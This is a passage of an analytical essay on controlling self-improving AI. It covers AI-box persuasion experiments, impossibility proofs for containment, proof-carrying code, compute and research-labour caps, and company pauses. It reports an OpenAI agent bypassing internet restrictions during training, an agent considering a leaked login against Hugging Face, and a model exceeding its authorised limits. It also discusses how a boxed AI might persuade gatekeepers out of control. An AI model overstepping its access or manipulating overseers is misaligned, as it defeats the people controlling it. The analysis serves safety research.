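All these designs try to remove the AI's incentive or means to manipulate people. If they fail, the operator has to resist persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, tested whether people could do this in role-plays in 2002. He played a boxed AI and talked by text with a person playing the gatekeeper, who only had to refuse to let him out. He was not allowed to offer real-world inducements, such as money.

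Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002) names the first two gatekeepers as Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. According to Arepo's forum post *AI in a box* (2011), both let Yudkowsky out, although one had thought this unlikely and the other impossible. The players published the decisions but not the conversations. Yudkowsky later played three more games with money at stake, winning one and losing two, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*.

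Very little follows from three releases in five games. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would fit a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they were volunteers interested in the subject, and they all faced the same opponent. Without transcripts, nobody else can judge the arguments. A real gatekeeper would have much more to lose, but a real system could have months rather than two hours and might be more persuasive than any person.

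There is now much better evidence on how persuasive AI is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

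| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. After 43 of them had practised against the AI and studied its replies, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7p.

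These participants were not guarding anything, and they lost nothing by changing a rating. Nobody had asked them to resist persuasion or told them whether they were talking to an AI. A gatekeeper would know they were talking to an AI, would have a duty to refuse, and might need a colleague's agreement to open the box. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, but changing one's mind about a policy is much easier than breaking a rule one has agreed to enforce. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again months later, though a gatekeeper could open the box before that happened.

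The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When they held it to about the length and speed of the coached debaters' messages, its lead over the debaters disappeared. Slowing an oracle down and shortening its answers is therefore an easy and useful precaution. However, the slower AI was still as persuasive as an expert. The restriction cut its output from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350, but reduced its persuasive effect by only about 30%.

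The experiments also suggest that operators may not recognise bad answers. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and whether participants thought their partner, AI or human, had lied had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were false. The participants were members of the public in short conversations, and experts with time to check would probably do better.

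### When the answer is a successor

Self-improvement makes the dilemma worse because the useful answers are designs, code and training data for a successor, and a box does not contain their effects once people take them out and use them.

A narrow channel cannot carry a successor, because a neural network with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits. The operators could instead write a menu of possible designs and let the system choose one, which would keep its own code out of the successor. But over ten generations, choosing from 1,000 options each time would select one path out of 10^30, and nobody could examine more than a tiny fraction of the alternatives.

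Engineers can check some parts of a design, such as whether a new training method achieves the same test scores with half the computing power. That check would not show whether the method also gives the successor an unwanted aim, or a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances.

To score a counterfactual oracle's design for a successor during an erasure, an automatic system would have to build and test a successor that no person had reviewed. The successor could then affect the world even though nobody had read the oracle's answer, which defeats the purpose of hiding it.

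In the sealed room, the operator has to reward the agent's design for a successor before leaving. Training and testing a successor can take months, so the operator must either judge the design on how convincing it looks or bring a computing cluster into the room. The agent would have no reason to sabotage the successor for later advantage, but it would also have no reason to make the successor safe beyond what the operator could verify. The operator's defence against blackmail is to do nothing with the answer, which would make the exercise pointless here. The successor would not share the agent's indifference to the outside world unless people built that in again.

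A contained system might be safer as a critic of designs that people had written. Engineers could confirm each flaw it reported before changing anything. But it could still influence the successor by leaving some flaws unreported.

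## Whether containment can be proved

Fixing flaws one at a time can't show that a box has none left. A mathematical proof might, without relying on anyone to have thought of every flaw. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues argue that the limits of computing rule out such a guarantee for a superintelligence. Their theorem is correct, but it proves much less than the title suggests.

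### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten finishes. A program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture finishes only if a counterexample exists, so predicting whether it will stop is as hard as settling the conjecture. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists.

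Suppose somebody had a program, H, that could always correctly predict whether a given program would stop on a given input. They could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary is given its own text, H predicts what Contrary itself will do and Contrary does the opposite, so H is wrong whichever prediction it makes.

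People can still predict what a great many programs will do. They just cannot have one method that works for all of them.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a procedure Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm people and "false" if it would not. A second procedure, Control(R, D), blocks R in the first case and lets it run in the second. They then define a program that takes any other program T and its input I:

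```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Running T does no damage, because T is isolated from the outside world. HarmHumans() stands for some explicit harmful action that takes a finite time. HaltHarm moves on to this action if T stops and never reaches it if T runs forever, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops.

Anyone with a working Harm procedure could apply it to HaltHarm, with any T and I, and learn whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist, and Control cannot work without one. To extend this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could simulate any program and that its programming language includes a harmful action. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

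The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the core of this argument goes back to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953, Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the example of whether a program leaves a certain part of the memory untouched. The mathematics is not in dispute, and *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof.

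### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that always reaches the right verdict in a finite time for every possible program and input. It allows a procedure that works only for some programs, or one that sometimes returns "unknown". Control has to let every harmless program run, but operators could instead block any program they cannot show to be safe. This would stop many harmless programs, but operators would not have to let a harmful one through.

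So the theorem does not show that any particular system is impossible to verify. CSER compares it to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, although particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. The 2021 journal version of the argument is more careful than the 2016 original, since it claims only that "total containment" is impossible and accepts that approximate solutions may be useful.

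The theorem also leaves open whether a box can hold a system. It assumes that the program has a harmful action available, whereas a box is meant to remove such actions. On a computer with no means of affecting anyone, HarmHumans() would do nothing, whether or not T stopped. Even on a connected computer, a monitor could let T run and intervene only if the program reached HarmHumans(), without predicting whether T would stop. Real harmful actions are not labelled, so the monitor might fail to recognise one, but that difficulty is separate from the halting problem.

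Real computers also have finite memory, which makes their halting problem solvable in principle. A closed machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so if it is still running after 2^n steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. This is little help in practice, because even a kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

Roman Yampolskiy, who is generally pessimistic about control, accepts the main limitation of the argument from Rice's theorem. In *On Controllability of AI*, he writes that the theorem covers arbitrary programs and that safety researchers "correctly argue" that they can design a particular AI with the properties they want. But he doubts that they will get the chance. A top AI conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as others, he calculates only about a 9%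 chance that the first general AI will come from people who designed it for safety. Otherwise, we would have to deal with an arbitrary one.

Conference attendance is weak evidence about who will build which AI systems. The theorem also does not rule out verifying a particular program, even one designed without safety in mind. But Yampolskiy is right that people may have to verify systems that nobody built to be verified, such as today's large neural networks.

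### Broader impossibility claims

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. Complete control here means fully predicting a system's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. But safety does not require full prediction. A programmer who cannot predict any of a chess program's moves can still prove that they will all be legal.

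Haider gives five reasons. One is the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, which has the limits already described. Another is that a system can neither obey nor disobey the order "Disobey this order", so no system can carry out every order that people can put into words. But ignoring this one would harm nobody.

Haider's argument that safety is unverifiable relies on Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can also prove A. Haider takes A to be "this AI is safe" and concludes that the system might prove A even if A were false. But a system that proves only true statements could not prove that conditional if A were false, because it would then also prove A. Löb's theorem also does not stop the system, or an outside checker, from proving A directly. An agent that has to trust its successor's reasoning does face an obstacle related to this theorem,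 but Haider's proof does not establish that obstacle.

The remaining two reasons are that nobody can fully codify morality and that some AI designs fail to accept shutdown. The first is a serious obstacle to defining harm, but a much smaller one to writing a narrow rule such as "open no network connection". The second is based on examples of designs that fail, which cannot show that every design would. Haider recommends putting resources into monitoring, human oversight and risk management, which is sensible even without an impossibility proof.

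### Building systems that people can check

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Engineers have used it for train scheduling, and *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites seL4, an operating-system core that people verified with "gargantuan effort". One response to the theorem is to build AI systems only from a class of programs that people can formally verify.

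Restricting the programs an AI can run makes it less general. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this restriction for superintelligence because people want such a system to work on problems like epidemics and climate change, which requires taking in the state of the world and using the full power of a general programming language. CSER replies that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. That is a good answer to the theorem, but AI agents that do research have to write and run new programs all the time. A system that could not do this would be easier to verify but of little use for self-improvement.

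In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed allowing only finite systems that always halt, so that people could in principle check every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that this makes a single fixed system checkable in principle, but not necessarily in a feasible amount of time. For example, a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs. A system that is guaranteed to halt could also do harm before it stops.

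### Running only what carries a proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro propose that computers run a powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification. This extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Ideally, the hardware would check the proofs.

An AI could write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, and would not have to trust the AI or understand the proof. One existing checker is 300 lines long. Finding a proof can be extremely hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick.

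The scheme avoids the halting problem because the checker only has to judge programs that come with a proof. As a result, it rejects safe programs whose proofs nobody has found. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is right in principle, but a proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so a failed search does not show whether the program has a flaw.

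The specification is a harder problem, because a proof establishes only what the specification covers. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of an easy specification is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. One of OpenAI's agents considered using a leaked login against Hugging Face. If that login still worked, using it would have satisfied this specification.

"Don't harm humans" is much harder to express formally. It requires a definition of harm and a model of how a program's outputs affect people, so a proof about a program that designs molecules would have to include enough biology to distinguish a medicine from a poison. Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to have such a specification, and argue that narrower guarantees, especially in cybersecurity, are valuable in the meantime.

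A proof also applies only to a mathematical model of a machine, and the real machine may differ. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip, where a rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door. A proof that a program never uses the network would likewise not rule out Lampson's covert channels unless the model included them.

The greatest practical drawback may be having to give up neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro consider their inner workings "far too messy" to verify easily, and expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. Instead, a neural network would learn a task, and then AI tools would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They expect no loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning a task rather than carrying it out. Nobody has done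 this for anything like a leading language model. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late.

Researchers can prove some things about a large network as it stands, such as that it will finish its calculation and produce a number between 0 and 1. Such a proof would not show whether acting on that number was safe.

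### Accepting some risk of error

People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and operators could likewise settle for strong evidence that an AI system is unlikely to cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues accept in the 2021 version that the error rate can at best be very small, never zero. Tegmark and Omohundro say that proving bad outcomes are improbable enough is an open research problem, so most of the evidence currently has to come from testing.

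If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But an automated workforce doing a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a hostile and capable system would look for the rare cases in which safeguards fail, so a low failure rate on ordinary tasks could be misleading.

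### Proofs for successors

Each successor is a new program, so a proof about its predecessor does not cover it. People must either produce a new proof for each successor or prove something about every program the system might write.

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next. He applies Rice's theorem to this rule to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

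This claim is too strong if he means it to apply to every individual system. Suppose the first program meets a specification, and the hardware allows a successor to replace it only if the successor comes with a valid proof that it meets the same specification. Then every later program meets it too, however much its behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem covers arbitrary rules for self-modification, but people could choose this rule because it preserves the property they want.

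He also objects that an AI capable of auditing a general AI would itself need an auditor, and so on without end. That is a fair objection to an auditor that relies on its own judgement, but a proof checker can stay the same few hundred lines of code while the systems it checks become more capable. Finding the proofs may become much harder, however.

For this to work, every successor must be unable to alter the checker or run on hardware without one. The specification must also remain adequate. A rule against breaking into computers might cover most of the danger from one system but not from a successor that could persuade people to give it access. If nobody can find a proof for the next system, self-improvement stops, which is safe but gives a developer in a race a strong reason to skip the check.

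Without proofs, the risk of error accumulates. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky's requirement that the cumulative probability of failure stay low over many rounds of self-modification. If each check has a 1% chance of approving a dangerous successor, the chance of approving at least one in 50 generations is about 40%. One way to keep the total risk below 2% indefinitely would be to halve the error rate with each check, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, even though each system examined would be more capable than the last.

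## Limiting the compute and labour that drive self-improvement

A limit on chips or research labour applies to whatever system is using them, so nobody has to understand a successor before limiting it, whereas a box or a proof has to fit the particular system it controls. Ord lists options including limits on how much capabilities can rise in a month, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on particular approaches to self-improvement.

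The feedback model shows how these options differ. If AI does all the research, research labour, E, is proportional to the number of chips running AI researchers, C, multiplied by the quality of the software, A. Leaving out a constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

A cap on chips slows the whole loop but does not stop it from accelerating, because r is λ/β, which does not depend on C.

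### Caps on computing power

Suppose a rule cut the chips available for automated research to a tenth. If λ is 1, every doubling of software quality takes ten times as long. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling would have taken six months, ten doublings would then take about 22 years instead of 26 months. If λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work, each doubling takes only about three times as long. In both cases, each doubling still takes less time than the one before.

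A cap on compute would slow self-improvement more if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, better algorithms would not remove this compute bottleneck, because they make experiments and training more efficient in the same proportion.

Another option is to cap training runs. In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25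 operations. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to move it to a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

Clusters below the 16-chip limit would be hard to monitor, but they are slow. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

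### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year, because more efficient algorithms produce a better model from the same number of operations. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The table shows how two years of efficiency gains, at different rates, affect a cap of 10^24 operations. The last column gives the time 16 H100s would need, after those two years, to train a model as good as 10^24 operations would have produced at the start.

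| Efficiency multiplies each year by | Effective compute under the cap after two years | Cap needed to cancel the gain | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 1 times | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 3 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6 to 7 months |
| 6 | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 50 days |
| 60 | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^20 | 12 hours |

At a factor of 3, regulators could keep up by regularly lowering the cap, as MIRI's draft allows. At a factor of 60, they would have to lower the cap well below the level at which monitoring begins, and a cluster small enough to hide could do the work overnight.

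All three rates have some support. Tadepalli relies mainly on an estimate that the computing power needed to run a model with a given score on graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year. That estimate comes from the prices of a small set of freely downloadable models over a short period, so he pools it with three estimates based on training. The pooled estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or slightly more than sixfold a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls.

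These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The cost of running a model need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one, and progress may be faster on one benchmark than on another. Catching up may also be easier than advancing the frontier, since a developer can learn from existing models. The right figure therefore depends on the purpose of the cap. The catch-up rate matters if the cap is meant to stop more developers from building something that one company already has, while the frontier rate matters more if the cap is meant to prevent something new.

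Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap on training, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. For example, Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. But companies could still use existing AI systems to develop better algorithms, which could weaken the cap's effect sooner.

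### Restricting the use of AI in research

Restricting the use of AI in AI research weakens the link between better software and more research labour. If people did all the research, that link would disappear, and progress would return to the pace the human workforce could sustain.

A partial restriction could also work. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even unlimited computing power cannot raise research output above

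L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is what the human researchers could produce alone and σ measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. He uses 0.61 for σ. If a law reserved half of all research tasks for people, output could then never exceed about six times the human level. Reserving a tenth would allow about 370 times. The ceiling is much lower if tasks can't make up for one another at all: twice the human level in the first case and ten times in the second.

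Better software does not raise this ceiling while the share of tasks reserved for people stays fixed. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. In this model, reserving tasks for people ends the acceleration, which a cap on chips cannot do.

It would be much harder to enforce, though. Regulators would need a list of research tasks and a way to tell whether a person or an AI had done each one. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only totals. A person who approves an AI's experimental plan after a minute's reading has arguably done the planning. Inc. Russia (2026), reporting on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to the prime minister, says that in August AI did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision and played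 a substantial part in more than 90% of its research work. Depending on its wording, a ban could therefore affect about a quarter of the tasks, if it covered only research led by AI, or nearly all the work, if it covered any research in which AI took part.

California has the same problem of definition. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety measures, some of them from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and recommends a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A law with that definition might not cover any current company, since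 people still direct the research. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the recommendation more broadly, as allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI, which could cover ordinary coding assistants.

The recommendations have no legal force. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they need the legislature's approval, and CalMatters reports that legislators can propose new bills from 7 December.

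Others want faster action. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*, Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. He spoke on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. A law would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, examines how to do so.

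### A minimum time between generations

Regulators could also limit how often a new system joins AI research. Progress can reach a vertical asymptote, growing without limit in a finite time, only if the time between generations approaches zero, so a required minimum would rule this out. Ord proves that larger gains per generation cannot produce an asymptote if generation times shrink too slowly.

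If the nth generation takes 1/n years, capability stays finite at every date, even if each generation multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current level. If generation times shrink only slightly faster, so that the nth takes 1/n^1.01 years, capability grows without limit as a finite date approaches, even if the nth generation adds just 1/n to it.

Ord has in mind a minimum set by practical constraints, but the same reasoning should apply to one set by law. The following calculation is an inference from the feedback model, not a published result. It assumes that r is 1.5, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. It also assumes that a company may put a new generation of AI researchers to work only once a year, while the existing generation continues its research. After two years, software would be about 7.6 times better than at the start, compared with 187 times in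 an uninterrupted loop. Ten doublings would take a little over four years instead of 26 months.

That delay is useful because it would give people a year to check each successor, but the jump from one system to the next would grow every year. Software would improve by a factor of 2.5 in the first year, 3.1 in the second, 4.2 in the third, 6.9 in the fourth and almost 15 in the fifth.

A minimum interval therefore works better with a limit on the size of each step, like the one Chan and colleagues suggest. If software could at most double each year, ten doublings would take at least ten years, whatever the value of r. However, it is unclear how to measure the increase. Ord points out that the same progress in chess programs looks linear on the standard rating scale but exponential in the odds of winning.

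It is also unclear what counts as a generation. Designing the initial training of a new model takes months, but an agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. A law that covered only new training runs would miss these quicker loops. Ord expects them to run out of improvements fairly soon if the model itself stays the same, so the law might still work. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

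### Thresholds for stopping

Under a threshold rule, development continues unrestricted until a system reaches a specified level and then stops, so dA/dt drops to zero. Its success depends on choosing the right measure and setting the level low enough.

Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. The model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was dangerous partly because OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration, which a count of operations does not measure. A company can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools or more time to think.

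A threshold could instead depend on the pace of progress, like Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one, which the company said in August it had not reached. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's later estimate as a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range from 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, a developer that wanted to be sure of acting before the true speed-up reached 2 would have to act when the measured speed-up was about 1.3. At that point the true figure could be below 1, meaning no speed-up at all.

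Crossing Anthropic's threshold would not stop the research either. Rodriguez says that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

A threshold for limiting compute or labour would be unworkable if it required proof of an intelligence explosion. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that one is under way, because the outcome depends on how returns behave at levels nobody has reached yet. Measurements of AI capability are also too rough to pick up the small differences that have huge effects near the boundary between different kinds of growth. A workable threshold would have to rest on something people can observe now, such as a dangerous skill or the share of research that AI does, and it would sometimes stop development unnecessarily.

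### Seeing inside the companies

All these limits assume that regulators know what is happening inside AI companies, but at the moment they mostly do not. According to Inc. Russia's account of the AISI letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to them. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) treats even a limited view of companies' work towards self-improving AI as unusual.

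Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures on automation and the pace of progress. Better estimates of r would require companies to reveal how they divide spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.

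California's report recommends part of this, a requirement that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That amount corresponds roughly to C in the feedback model and is probably easier to audit than the share of research done by AI. Disclosing it could also reveal rapid changes. Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of 2026.

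Disclosure is useful only if someone independent checks it. Chan and colleagues suggest evaluating systems before companies deploy them internally, or placing auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get further work. California's report recommends licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign the evaluations.

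### Voluntary pauses

Companies have shown that they can stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning meant for deployed models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

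The companies made these pauses because of security failures, not the speed of progress, and each decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The pauses may have made the systems safer, but they are not evidence that a company would stop for long if its competitors kept going.

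Anthropic has openly made its restraint depend on competitors. It used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped this promise in February and would no longer pause without a significant lead. This is understandable for one company, but it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. A lead may also be short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four months.

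In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

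Governments could make limits binding, but the US government has refused to slow down. Jefferson Public Radio reports that President Trump wants faster development because of competition from China and called the proposals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". MIRI's treaty needs the United States to help lead it, so it is unlikely to be adopted under this policy. California can regulate some of the largest developers without federal help, but it cannot bind developers in other countries.

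### The case against limits

Slowing AI research also delays its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other advances by years or decades, so a delay might mean that some people die waiting for them. A limit on all automated research would also slow safety research, which AI could accelerate, although a narrower limit could exempt it.

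Governments might also abuse the power to limit automated research. For instance, a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Chan and colleagues still want governments to develop this power, but to weigh the risk of abuse when they do.

The most difficult objection is that limits reward developers who ignore them. In the earlier example, a developer that ignored the yearly interval would have software about 25 times better than a compliant rival's after two years. If the developers most willing to break the rules were also the least careful, a limit could leave them with the most dangerous systems. This is a good argument for making limits verifiable and international. It is a weaker argument against having any limits, because an unrestricted race also pushes careful developers to hurry.

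Limits could also lead to a sudden jump in effective compute when they end. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year during a two-year cap, and developers then repeated the largest permitted run with the improved algorithms, effective compute would increase 36-fold. The jump would be larger if they also used chips accumulated during the cap. Lifting the cap gradually would reduce this problem.

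How people use the extra time therefore matters a lot. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they need to stop later, when stopping matters most. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking only for himself. He thinks that if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%.

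## Building systems with limited aims

Designers could limit what a system tries to achieve, instead of capping its chips and labour, so that even a very able system does its task and leaves everything else alone. A system designed to prove a single theorem, rather than as many as possible, soon runs out of uses for more computing power.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates limiting what a system can do from shaping its aims. He puts domesticity, his term for giving a system modest ambitions, in the second group. Such a system keeps all its abilities, so if its designers give it the wrong aims, it will use those abilities to pursue them.

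### Stopping at good enough

A maximiser looks for the plan with the highest expected score. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set level. If the score is the number of paperclips made and the level is nine, a satisficer will accept a plan with a 90% chance of making ten paperclips.

This is different from maximising a score capped at nine. An agent doing that would still gain from being more certain that its nine paperclips exist, and might use enormous resources to count them again and again.

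The satisficer's weakness is that its rule does not choose between acceptable plans. A harmless plan to make ten paperclips is acceptable, but so is a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101, because its expected total is also ten. The design therefore relies on the system happening to pick a harmless plan.

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that it might not be. His paper *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that a maximiser of some score does at least as well on average as a satisficer of the same score, so turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way for a self-improving satisficer to reach its target.

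A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. The satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. The satisficer can predict that it would take the nine, so it expects 8.5 on average, which is below its target. A maximiser would choose the ten, which raises the average to nine, so the satisficer rewrites itself as a maximiser before the toss.

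Other readers correctly replied that a satisficer already on course to reach its target has no reason to change. The post's title is therefore too strong, since becoming a maximiser is usually only one of many acceptable plans. But a safety measure has to rule out the dangerous plan, and satisficing still permits it. Requiring the expected score never to fall below the target doesn't help either. Armstrong notes that the system could then blind itself or switch itself off once it was satisfied, so that it never received evidence that would lower the expected score.

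### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would search for the most profitable plan, however strange. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those human traders use, ranks them by expected profit, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

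*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. If P(x) is the probability of plan x among the ordinary plans, the quantilizer chooses x with probability P(x)/q if the plan is above the cut-off and never if it is below. (Plans exactly at the cut-off share whatever probability is left.) No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that

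expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

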